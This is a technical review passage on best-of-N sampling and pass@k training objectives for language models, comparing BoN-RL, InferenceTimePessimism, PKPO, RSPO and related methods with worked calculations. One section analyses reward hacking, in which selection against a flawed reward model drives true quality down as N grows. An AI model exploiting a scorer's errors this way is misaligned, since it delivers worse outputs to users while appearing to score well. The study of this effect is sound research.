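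The best method depended on how the system would select answers. BoN-RL-S and BoN-RLB, which train with the true reward as the selector, improved best-of-32 accuracy under the learned verifier but did substantially worse than BoN-RL-V. However, BoN-RL-V hardly raised pass@N. All three methods had access to the true reward, so this is good evidence that training adapted the model to the particular selector. It also suggests that a developer who replaces the verifier after training may lose part of the benefit.

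Ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's score performed poorly. This comparison is harder to interpret because that method optimised only $r$, while BoN-RL-V was also trained on the true reward. A more direct control would train the model on the true reward for single responses and then use the learned verifier to select among 32, but the main comparison of best-of-32 accuracy doesn't include it.

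BoN-RL-V gained about four points both with one response and with best-of-32, so selection added roughly as much after training as before. Chow and colleagues describe the gains as larger at high $N$, and they suggest that training with 32 samples lets the model explore more solutions and so improves all settings. The rounded figures fit equally well with a general improvement in accuracy from training on correct answers. Whatever the cause, the model improved with many samples without losing single-response accuracy.

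Modelling the selection step helped more clearly in supervised training. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct Gemini solutions made Gemma 2B significantly worse, whereas BoN-SFT improved best-of-N accuracy, with the largest gain when it modelled 32 samples. Chow and colleagues also distilled the base model's own samples in four ways, including training on the best of 16 and on the majority answer. All four improved best-of-N accuracy, but none matched BoN-RL-V.

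The number of training samples strongly affected pass@32. With 16 samples instead of 32, BoN-RLB and BoN-RLB(P) reached 60% and BoN-RL-S reached 58%. All three beat STaR, which fine-tunes on correct answers without modelling selection and reached 55%. However, if these figures are comparable with the main results, none of the methods beat the 60.0% that Gemma 2B scored before training. With 32 samples, BoN-RL-S overtook the other two. Chow and colleagues think the weights of BoN-RLB become unstable as the number of samples grows.

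The gains carried over to two mathematics benchmarks not used in training, Functional MATH and MathOdyssey. BoN-RL-V, trained at temperature 1.0, also beat the base model at 0.1 and 1.5. The nine-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on MATH, with BoN-RL-V best under the learned verifier and BoN-RL-S best on pass@N.

### Later tests

Later experiments on other model families test altered versions of the method. *The Best of N Worlds* includes a simplified version in a comparison on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a seven-billion-parameter programming model. This version rewards only the highest-scoring of eight responses, relative to the batch average. Training with it raised the average single-response score on all five programming benchmarks, for example from 0.317 to 0.375 on CodeContests. With the best of 128 responses, the trained model scored slightly below the original on four of the five,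 for example 0.702 compared with 0.710 on CodeContests.

This simplification leaves out the $\lambda_N$ term and the weights based on the failure probability $p$. With binary rewards, it would weight each correct response by $p$, as ordinary training with an average baseline does, whereas the pass@8 gradient weights it by $8p^7$. The loss at 128 samples is therefore weak evidence about the full method. The paper's own estimator, one of several later pass@k methods, improved the best-of-128 score on all five benchmarks.

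Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested their own implementation of BoN-RLB on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. With three branches of three nodes, the model started at a success rate of about 20% and learned to solve the task. With five branches of five nodes, ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded but BoN-RLB failed. The model's outputs degenerated into repeated characters under a weak KL penalty, and under a stronger one the model stayed stable but did not learn.

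Prakash and Buvanesh attribute their result to large negative updates on prompts that the model nearly always fails. Their formula for the wrong-answer weight differs from the original, and for $N=8$ it gives a value between 7 and 8 at every $p$. Since they cap the weights at 3, every wrong answer that the system delivered received the maximum penalty, even on easier prompts. The experiment therefore isn't a clean replication, though it shows that a version of the method can be fragile.

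The model initially never solved the hardest graphs, which had ten branches of ten nodes, and every algorithm tested on them failed. Pass@N cannot help here because its gradient is zero when the model never produces a correct answer. The wrong-answer term also averages to zero, but individual samples still get large weights, so it adds only noise. Mixing easier graphs into the training data let ordinary reinforcement learning solve the hardest ones.

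None of these experiments applies the full BoN-RL gradient to a model much larger than Gemma 9B. Accuracy does not always fall at large $N$ with a learned verifier. *AgentV-RL* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter verifier, stronger than the Gemma one, with which best-of-N accuracy kept rising as $N$ increased from 32 to 128. It reached 53.3% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems much harder than most of MATH. Imperfect verifiers are still commonly used for selection. *FUSE* (2026) notes that such schemes have been credited as a major contributor to gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that a verifier's reliability can vary from one question to the next.

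## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Best-of-N returns the response with the highest score. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a larger batch contains more extreme examples of both. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average zero over all responses, but the highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of about 3.5, half from quality and half from error. With a perfect scorer, the selected response would have an average quality of about 2.5. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

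Extra samples still help in this example because half of every additional point of score is real quality. Quality starts to fall only when higher scores near the top of the range go with worse responses.

### A scorer that is wrong about its favourites

Suppose a reward model ranks 95% of responses correctly, so that their true quality equals their rank $u$, but the 5% that it scores highest are worthless and have quality 0. This reward model would still order about 90% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-N avoids the faulty 5% only if all $N$ samples do, and the average true quality is

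$$\int_0^{0.95}u\cdot Nu^{N-1}\,du=\frac{N}{N+1}\,0.95^{\,N+1}.$$

| $N$ | Average rank by score | Deliveries from the faulty 5% | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 10% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 34% | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 |

If the faulty share is $\alpha$, the best $N$ is about $1/\sqrt\alpha$. That is 4 samples for a share of 5%, 10 for 1% and 100 for 0.01%, so making the share 100 times smaller raises the best $N$ only tenfold.

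Khalaf and colleagues tested a similar case with 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, altering the scores so that higher-scoring responses at the top of the range were worse. They compared best-of-N with soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its score. When the reversal affected the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen $\lambda$ had a 10% higher expected true reward than best-of-N from about 50 samples onwards.

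They also state a theorem that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as $N$ grows. Their algorithm HedgeTune relies on this to find the best $N$. It takes a set of responses with both scores and true rewards, and solves for the $N$ at which the derivative of the expected true reward is zero.

The theorem is too general because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose a response is correct if its score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Accuracy is then 40% with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. True reward does have a single peak if quality rises and then falls only once as the score increases. A developer who can't be sure of that should plot true reward over the whole range of $N$ instead of relying on one solution of the equation.

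### Measurements of the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made early systematic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements for every value of $N$ would have been impractical, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. As $N$ grew, the gold score of the selected responses first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

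Khalaf and colleagues repeated this design with proxy models of 44 million parameters and 12,600 responses per prompt. They found the same rise and fall with some proxies. Other proxies' scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, so the best choice was to take a single response.

Tasks with known answers don't need a gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and selected among them with OASST, a general-purpose reward model. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $N=512$. On BigBench-Hard, which contains varied reasoning tasks far from the reward model's usual material, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

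In one example, the reward model gave the highest score among 1,000 responses to a wrong answer. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task was to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The response set out numbered steps but took half of David's 100 pounds instead of half of Sarah's 400, so it gave a difference of 50 pounds instead of 100. It also did not use the requested answer format.

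A better reward model can delay the drop in accuracy until $N$ is much larger. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* reports tests of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on GSM8K with 8,192 samples. Selecting with OASST lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single response, but selecting with ArmoRM, a larger reward model, raised it by 13.1%. The decline that Chow and colleagues saw with Gemma therefore depended on their verifier as well as their choice of $N$.

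### Coverage and regret

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives a theory of how much an imperfect reward model must cost. It compares the delivered responses with those of some better policy $\pi^*$. The regret is the difference in expected true reward, and the bounds depend on two quantities. One is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy, written $\varepsilon^2$. The other is the coverage coefficient,

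$$C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which measures how rare the better policy's responses are under the reference. If the reference is correct 10% of the time and $\pi^*$ gives the same correct answers all the time, $C$ is 10. A large $C$ means that good responses are rare, so a system needs many samples to find one, and also that the reward model's average error reveals little about how well it judges them. No method that works only from samples, their scores and their probabilities can guarantee a regret much below $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$.

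For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most

$$\frac CN+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the risk that the batch contains nothing as good as $\pi^*$ would produce, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second is the harm from scoring errors. Best-of-N makes no response more than $N$ times as likely as under the reference, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error on delivered responses to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. Errors can come close to this limit if they are concentrated. If the reward model overrates 1% of responses by 0.1 each, enough to rank them first, the mean squared error is only 0.0001, but best-of-100 delivers one of those responses 63% of the time.

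The best compromise is an $N$ of about $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which gives a regret of about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Cutting the squared error by a factor of 1,000 lowers this regret by a factor of 10, while the ideal regret, $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, falls by a factor of 32. No choice of $N$ avoids this gap in general, because for every $N$ there are problems on which best-of-N has about this much regret. The gap disappears when $\pi^*$ makes no response more than about $C$ times as likely as the reference does. This holds for right-or-wrong tasks, where best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is close to ideal.

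### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-N, one number determines both how widely the system searches and how strongly it trusts the scores. The paper's own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates them by adding a parameter $\beta$:

1. Draw $N$ responses and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the weights $w(y)=\max\{0,(\hat r(y)-\lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1 over the batch, where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score.
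3. Go through a batch of responses in order, accepting each with probability $w(y)/M$. Here $M$ is the weight of a response with the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted response, or one extra sample from the reference if the batch runs out.

The delivered distribution is approximately $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,w(y)$. It maximises expected score minus $\beta$ times the $\chi^2$-divergence. This divergence equals $(C_\pi-1)/2$, where $C_\pi$ is the delivered policy's coverage coefficient. The objective therefore penalises $C_\pi$, the quantity that allows scoring errors to do damage.

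With the faulty reward model from the table and $\beta=1/8$, the threshold is the median and the weight is $8(u-0.5)$. The system never delivers a response from the lower-scored half, and it makes the top-scored responses four times as likely, however many samples it draws. Average true quality settles at 0.65, slightly above the highest value best-of-N reaches.

Once $N$ exceeds roughly $1/\beta$, the regret is at most about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\varepsilon^2/\beta$. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ gives the best possible rate, $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and further samples do not weaken the bound. Accuracy can still decline as $N$ grows if it started above the guaranteed level. A developer has to tune $\beta$ because nobody knows $C$ or $\varepsilon$ for a real prompt.

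In the GSM8K test with OASST, where best-of-8192 lost 5.6%, InferenceTimePessimism gained 0.9%. With ArmoRM it gained 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-N. The comparison used the best $\beta$ for the new method but a fixed, very large $N$ for best-of-N, so it is better evidence that the method protects against a badly chosen $N$ than that it beats a well-chosen one. Many of the differences across tasks and reward models were within the margin of error. All the tasks have right-or-wrong answers, for which the theory predicts little advantage. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative because it penalizes every unusual response, whether or not the reward model is likely to score it incorrectly.

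### Why win rate changes the verdict

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring win rate against the reference instead of expected true reward. They describe the reward model by its pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, roughly the share of pairs of reference responses that it puts in the wrong order. Ignoring logarithms again, the regret of best-of-N in win rate is at most

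$$N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\mathcal E_N(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathcal E_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\max\Big\{0,\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-M\Big\}\right].$$

$\mathcal E_M$ is the part of $\pi^*$ that a policy cannot reproduce if it can make each response at most $M$ times as likely as the reference does. Sriraman and Block also prove that for any method there are cases in which its regret is at least about the minimum of $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\mathcal E_M$ over all $M$. Best-of-N with the right $N$ achieves this minimum up to a logarithmic factor, and no method can do this with substantially fewer samples.

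The number of samples a developer needs depends on the metric. Suppose one response in a thousand has a true reward of 1, and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. With a perfect scorer, going from 16 samples to 1,000 raises the expected reward from 0.11 to 0.67. The win rate only rises from 94% to 99.9%, because the best of 16 already beats nearly everything the reference model produces. A developer who cares about win rate can therefore stop early, but one who cares about expected reward has to search far into the high-reward tail, where a real reward model is least reliable.

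Measuring win rate instead of expected reward also limits the harm from mistakes. A wrong ordering loses at most one comparison, while the loss in expected reward depends on how much worse the delivered response is. The proof that best-of-N is suboptimal in expected reward relies on rare responses with very large differences in reward, which hardly affect the win rate.

The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. They also make different assumptions about the reward model. A reward model with a tiny squared error can still put many nearly equal responses in the wrong order. It can also order every response correctly but on a badly distorted scale, so a low pairwise error gives no guarantee about expected reward. For right-or-wrong answers, squared error and pairwise error are effectively equivalent, and both papers find tuned best-of-N close to optimal.

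Sriraman and Block make a good case for using win rate on ordinary chat preferences. But win rate is a poor guide where rare failures matter most, because it counts a loss the same whether the answer was dangerous or clumsy.

Even under win rate, too large an $N$ leads to reward hacking. Sriraman and Block propose drawing $N$ responses and returning one at random from the $N/M$ with the highest scores. With $M=4$ and the faulty reward model from the table, this rule gives an average quality of 0.68 for any large $N$. It raises no response's probability by more than a factor of four. Best-of-4 and InferenceTimePessimism with $\beta=1/8$ have the same limit, but this rule obtains the highest average score possible under it.

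Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism, even with the best $\beta$, has a larger regret in win rate than the top-$N/M$ rule by any chosen factor. Its weights depend on the size of the scores, so stretching the scale without changing the order changes its results. These are worst cases, and the paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often the difference would matter in practice. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a developer can tune $N$, because their alternative also needs tuning.

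### Adding a second source of evidence

Several other remedies check the score against other information about the response. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the frequency of each final answer. It discards answers that make up less than a share $\alpha$ of the samples and returns the $k$ highest-scoring answers that remain. If an answer has probability at least $\alpha$ under the reference, the reward model's error on it can be at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt\alpha$, since a larger error would by itself push the mean squared error above $\varepsilon^2$. The regret is then about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2/k}$ plus the error on the correct answer, and Di and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case.

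With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 500 samples for each MATH-500 problem, best-of-N chose a correct answer 83.6% of the time when allowed only one answer. Majority voting reached 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority reached 87.4% with the best of the reported thresholds, a lead over voting of five problems out of 500. With ten answers allowed, all three methods were within about half a point of each other. Best-of-Majority needs answers that repeat exactly, and its theory assumes a single correct one, so it doesn't suit open-ended writing.

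Yu and colleagues use unfamiliarity instead of frequency. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtract its prediction error from the score. On GSM8K, this raised peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% with 512 samples. The laundry response dropped from first to 996th out of 1,000. On BigBench-Hard, combining familiarity with the reward model's score made selection worse than using familiarity alone, lowering accuracy at $N=512$ from 22.1% to 11.0%.

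In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino instead learn how much to trust each language model and reward model. Their "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" samples a candidate according to a weighted sum of the language models' log-probabilities and the reward models' scores. They set the weights using 200 questions with known answers. A weight can be negative, which is useful when a scorer is consistently wrong. In a test on multiple-choice science questions with an artificial scorer, the best weight changed sign when the scorer's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing.

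On GSM8K, pooling four small language models tended to beat best-of-N with any one of them as the scorer, and accuracy rose more steadily with the number of samples. When the strongest of the four generated the candidates, all methods scored within a few points of each other. Wang and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. Like HedgeTune, their method requires true labels for a calibration set that resembles the deployed task.

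### Training for selection by the same flawed scorer

These results concern a fixed model. Training for best-of-N with the same reward model uses its scores twice, once to update the policy and again to choose among its samples. A policy trained on $\log u$ until it matches best-of-4 and then sampled with best-of-4 is equivalent to best-of-16 of the reference. With the faulty reward model from the table, that lowers average true quality from 0.62 to 0.39.

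The next table extends this calculation to the other training rewards from InfAlign. Every trained policy has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the reference, and the system samples four responses and returns the one with the highest score, using the same score as in training.

| Training reward | Win rate if the scorer were right | Deliveries from the faulty 5% | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
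| No training | 50% | 19% | 0.62 |
| $\log u$ | 80% | 56% | 0.39 |
| $u$ | 83% | 63% | 0.33 |
| $e^{10u}$ | 90% | 85% | 0.13 |

The reward that helps most when the scores are right also does the most damage when the top scores are wrong. A test with single responses could miss this problem, because the policy trained on $\log u$ has an average quality of 0.62 with one response, up from 0.45 before training. It becomes worse than the untrained model only when the system selects among several responses.

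The KL penalty protects only weakly here, because it lets a small group of responses become much more probable. The policies trained on $\log u$ and $e^{10u}$ have the same KL divergence, but the $\chi^2$-divergence of the second is more than twice as large. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* cites earlier work showing that a KL penalty can fail to achieve the $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ rate whatever its strength, while a $\chi^2$ penalty during training can achieve it. The paper leaves the joint design of training and selection as an open problem.

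This calculation does not show that inference-aware training must make reward hacking worse. Training can make good responses more common, which lowers $C$ and lets the system use fewer samples. The calculation also assumes ideal optimisation and that the responses the reward model scores in the top 5% are all worthless. InfAlign's gains under a separate judge are weak evidence against such a collapse in quality, because that judge may share the reward model's mistakes and InfAlign's reward-hacking test did not examine trained policies.

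Training with the true reward can correct for a flawed scorer by making the responses the scorer overrates less likely. Chow and colleagues' BoN-RL-V works this way. Its gains on MATH support training through a flawed scorer when correct answers are available, but they don't test InfAlign's situation, where the reward model supplies the only signal.

The best $N$ for the reference model may be wrong for the trained model, whichever signal the developer trains on. The reward model's error is averaged over the responses of the policy being sampled, and training changes those responses. If training makes some responses up to $d$ times as likely, the error term in the bound for best-of-N can grow from $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ to $\sqrt{dN\varepsilon^2}$. The developer therefore has to measure the reward model's accuracy again on samples from the trained model and use the results to choose a new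 $N$.

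## Training for the best of k attempts

An exact check, such as unit tests or an answer key, avoids the scoring errors of an imperfect reward model, so best-of-k achieves its full pass@k. Lack of variety in the model's attempts then limits the system.

### Does ordinary training reduce what k attempts can solve?

Reinforcement learning on single responses can raise pass@1 by moving probability onto solutions the model could already find, which researchers call sharpening. This leaves fewer alternatives for later attempts, so pass@k may stay flat or fall when $k$ is large. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *RSPO*, Yue and colleagues observed that base models beat their reinforcement-trained versions on pass@k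 at large $k$, and argued that the training may not add reasoning capacity.

Other experiments show the same effect during training. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Ordinary policy-gradient training gave the best pass@1 of the methods they compared, but its pass@8 fell as training went on. When they trained an 8B Llama model on MATH, ordinary training did well on pass@4, but pass@16 and pass@64 declined.

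Supervised fine-tuning can have this effect too. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) found that pass@N can fall as training with the standard cross-entropy loss continues, and attributed this to overconfidence. Its remedy is a loss called Direct Coverage Optimization, where "coverage" means pass@N:

$$-\log\big(1-(1-p)^N\big).$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With $N=1$, the loss is the ordinary $-\log p$. For larger $N$, its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by the positive-only weight that Chow and colleagues derived for best-of-N, with $1-p$ as the failure probability. With $N=8$ and $p=0.5$, the update is 3% as large as the ordinary one, so training largely stops raising the model's confidence in an answer that eight attempts would almost certainly include.

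Researchers still disagree about how general the loss in pass@k is. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of puzzle and tested it with eight sampled responses per question. On ARC-AGI-1, where the solver infers a rule from example grids, ordinary training raised pass@1 from 2.4% to 3.3% but lowered pass@k from 4.8% to 3.8%. On Enigmata, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles, it raised both pass@1, from 4.8% to 12.9%, and pass@k, from 10.1% to 21.3%. The drop on ARC-AGI-1 is only one percentage point, and eight attempts are too few to test a claim about large $k$.

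Zhang and colleagues accept Yue and colleagues' observation but dispute its interpretation. They argue that a model trained for one attempt should not be expected to excel at many, and that researchers should first agree on which $k$ measures reasoning capacity. In their experiments, training for several attempts beat training for one on the corresponding pass@k. But they compared trained models with each other, and trained for at most eight attempts, so this is not strong evidence that reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model would miss in hundreds of attempts.

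The evidence suggests that ordinary training often raises pass@k at small $k$ when the model has much to learn, but can lower pass@k at larger $k$ or later in training. Either way, a developer who plans to use several attempts can ask whether a different training signal would give a higher pass@k.

### One reward for a set of responses

Measuring pass@k is the first step. A developer who has drawn $n$ responses and found $c$ of them correct can estimate pass@k for any $k\le n$ by considering every set of $k$ responses among the $n$. A set fails only if all its members are wrong, so the estimate is

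$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With $n=8$ responses, $c=2$ of them correct, and $k=4$, there are 70 possible sets of four, and 15 contain only wrong responses, so the estimate is $1-15/70\approx0.79$. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 0.68, and this simpler estimate is too low on average. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove the known result that the counting estimate is unbiased, and also prove that no unbiased estimate exists when $n<k$.

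Training also needs a gradient. Ordinary training weights $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ by the response's own reward, usually minus an average. Under pass@k, the reward belongs to the whole set, and the most direct method gives it to every member:

$$\max(r_1,\dots,r_k)\sum_{i=1}^k\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

If the rewards are $(1,0,0,0)$, training reinforces the three wrong responses as strongly as the correct one. Zhang and colleagues call this "hitchhiking". The gradient estimate from each batch is noisy but still correct on average, because wrong responses also appear in sets that earn nothing, while a correct response never does. Tang and colleagues note that its variance grows in proportion to $k$, whereas in ordinary training extra samples reduce the variance.

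Tang and colleagues reduce the noise by giving each response credit only for what it adds to the set. Its advantage, the weight after subtracting a baseline, is

$$A_i=\max(r_1,\dots,r_k)-\max_{j\ne i}r_j .$$

The second term doesn't depend on response $i$, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. For rewards $(1,0,0,0)$, the correct response gets an advantage of 1 and the others get 0. For $(1,1,0,0)$, every advantage is 0, because removing any one response still leaves a correct one. With graded rewards, the best response's advantage is its reward minus the second-highest reward, and the others get 0.

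This removes hitchhiking, but many batches then give no training signal. On a right-or-wrong problem that the model solves with probability $p$, a batch of $k$ responses gives a signal only if exactly one is correct, which happens with probability $kp(1-p)^{k-1}$. With $k=8$, this probability is 7% when $p$ is 1%, 39% when $p$ is 12.5%, and 3% when $p$ is 50%.

The 70-billion-parameter model already had a pass@4 of about 90% on the MATH training problems, and training for four attempts brought no clear advantage there. On HARP, a harder collection of mathematics problems, the same method clearly raised pass@4 on the training problems.

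Tang and colleagues also tested a version that subtracts the average advantage from each advantage. For $(1,0,0,0)$ the advantages become $(0.75,-0.25,-0.25,-0.25)$, so wrong responses now become less likely. Tang and colleagues call this version biased because it maximises a mixture of the best reward, with weight $(k-1)/k$, and the second best, with weight $1/k$. That mixture is the average best reward left after removing one response at random, and the remaining $k-1$ responses are still independent. The method therefore trains exactly for max@(k−1) rather than max@k, so a set of eight responses trains the model for seven attempts.

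### Drawing more responses than k

Walder and Karkhanis separate the number of responses drawn, $n$, from the number of attempts to train for, $k$. Their method, PKPO, averages the leave-one-out advantage over every set of $k$ that the $n$ responses can form. For right-or-wrong answers, each correct response gets the weight

$$\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{\binom{n-c}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}$$

and each wrong one gets zero. The second fraction is the share of possible companion sets that would fail without this response. In the example with eight responses, two correct and $k=4$, it is 20/35, so the weight is 0.29. Treating all eight responses as one set would have given no signal, because two are correct.

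The benefit is greatest on problems that the model solves fairly often. With $k=8$ and $p=0.5$, two separate sets of eight responses give at least one nonzero advantage only 6% of the time. PKPO does so 77% of the time with the same 16 responses, because it needs only at least one correct response and seven wrong ones. The expected gradient is the same, but PKPO spreads it over many small updates instead of a few large ones.

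The method extends to graded rewards by sorting the responses by score. Suppose four responses score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and $k=2$. The top response is the better one in three of the six possible pairs, the next in two and the third in one, so the estimate of max@2 is $(3\times1+2\times0.5+1\times0.2)/6=0.7$. Each response's advantage is the margin by which it beats its partner, counted as zero when it loses and averaged over all six pairs. From best to worst, the advantages are 0.38, 0.13, 0.03 and 0. The second-best response gets some credit because it wins two of the pairs. Sorting avoids listing every set, so the calculation takes negligible time compared with generating the responses.

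An example from Walder and Karkhanis shows how the objective changes the best policy. The policy draws a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and training chooses the mean. The reward is the number squared if it lies between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. For a single attempt, the best mean is safely below 1. For larger $k$, it moves closer to 1, where more draws overshoot and get zero reward, but the best of the $k$ draws tends to score higher.

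Zhang and colleagues' method, RSPO, starts from the probability that a given response is the best of $k$. It avoids hitchhiking by never giving a group's reward to all its members. For right-or-wrong answers, its weights equal the PKPO weights above. The two methods' formulas for graded rewards also agree when no two responses tie.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 16 responses per prompt and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. The version that shares the group's reward got worse as $k$ rose from 2 to 8. RSPO beat it throughout and tended to do best when the training $k$ matched the evaluation $k$. The same pattern appeared with a seven-billion-parameter model and on two benchmarks created after Qwen2.5. The newer benchmarks are an important check because the model's training data probably included problems from three of the original five. The experiments are good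 evidence against hitchhiking, but they don't show that RSPO improves on PKPO, and it could hardly do so because the two methods use the same weights.

### Pass@k Training and its exact advantages

Chen and colleagues adapted GRPO, the group-based method, to the pass@k objective in three steps. The first version divides the responses to a prompt into separate groups of $k$, scores each group by its best member and gives every member the group's advantage. Poor responses can therefore get credit for a good response in their group, which is called hitchhiking. This version also needs many responses to form enough groups.

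The second version draws overlapping groups at random from the same responses. With 32 responses, it matched the pass@k that the first version reached with 128. But its performance fluctuated sharply around 400 training steps, and Chen and colleagues traced this to the random choice of groups.

The third version removes this randomness by calculating the average over all possible groups. Let $\bar R$ be the counting estimate of pass@k given earlier, and let $\sigma=\sqrt{\bar R(1-\bar R)}$ be the standard deviation of the group rewards. The advantages of correct and wrong responses are

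$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1-\bar R}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1-\bar R-\frac{\binom{n-c-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}\right).$$

In the example with eight responses, a correct response gets an advantage of 0.52 and a wrong one gets −0.17. Whenever the batch contains a correct response, every wrong one gets a negative advantage, so averaging over every group also removes hitchhiking.

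Chen and colleagues tested whether the early versions worked because they sometimes rewarded wrong answers, encouraging the model to try unusual ideas. They gave a positive reward to a random 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong responses. Performance fell on both pass@1 and pass@k, and fell further as the share rose. They also found that the wrong answers of the model trained for pass@k became more varied, while those of the ordinarily trained model did not.

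### Centring the advantage

PKPO and RSPO never give a response a negative weight. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage, because pushing down the log-probability of a response can make gradients explode. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) consider it a disadvantage in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. If the weights are positive on average, every sampled response gets a small average push upwards, whatever its quality. These pushes cancel over many batches but add noise to each one.

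Subtracting the average weight of the other responses works in ordinary training but biases the gradient under max@k. Response $i$ competes with the others, so their average weight depends on $i$'s reward. Takashiro and colleagues therefore recalculate each of the other weights as if response $i$ had never been drawn. They call this a "leave-two-out" baseline because each recalculation excludes both $i$ and the response being weighted from the competitors.

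The resulting advantage is the average best reward over sets of $k$ that contain the response, minus the average over sets of $k$ that don't. In the example with eight responses, sets containing a given correct response always succeed, and sets without it succeed 57% of the time, so that response's advantage is 0.43. Sets containing a given wrong response succeed 71% of the time, and sets without it succeed 86% of the time, so its advantage is −0.14. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they do in any batch. The table compares the methods on this example after multiplying by any constant, such as $k/n$, that the gradient formula includes.

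| Method | Weight on each correct response | Weight on each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Shared group reward, averaged over all sets | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| PKPO and RSPO | 0.29 | 0 |
| MaxPO, with the leave-two-out baseline | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| Pass@k Training | 0.52 | −0.17 |

The first three methods have the same expected gradient and differ only in noise. Takashiro and colleagues show that for a single prompt, the advantages of Pass@k Training are those of MaxPO multiplied by a positive number. Pass@k Training, from August 2025, therefore already had centred advantages. The zero-mean version by Tang and colleagues is also, up to a constant factor, MaxPO with $k-1$ attempts and $k$ responses. However, Pass@k Training divides its advantages by $\sigma$, which varies between prompts. This changes how much each prompt counts, so over a whole dataset the method doesn't follow the exact pass@k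 gradient.

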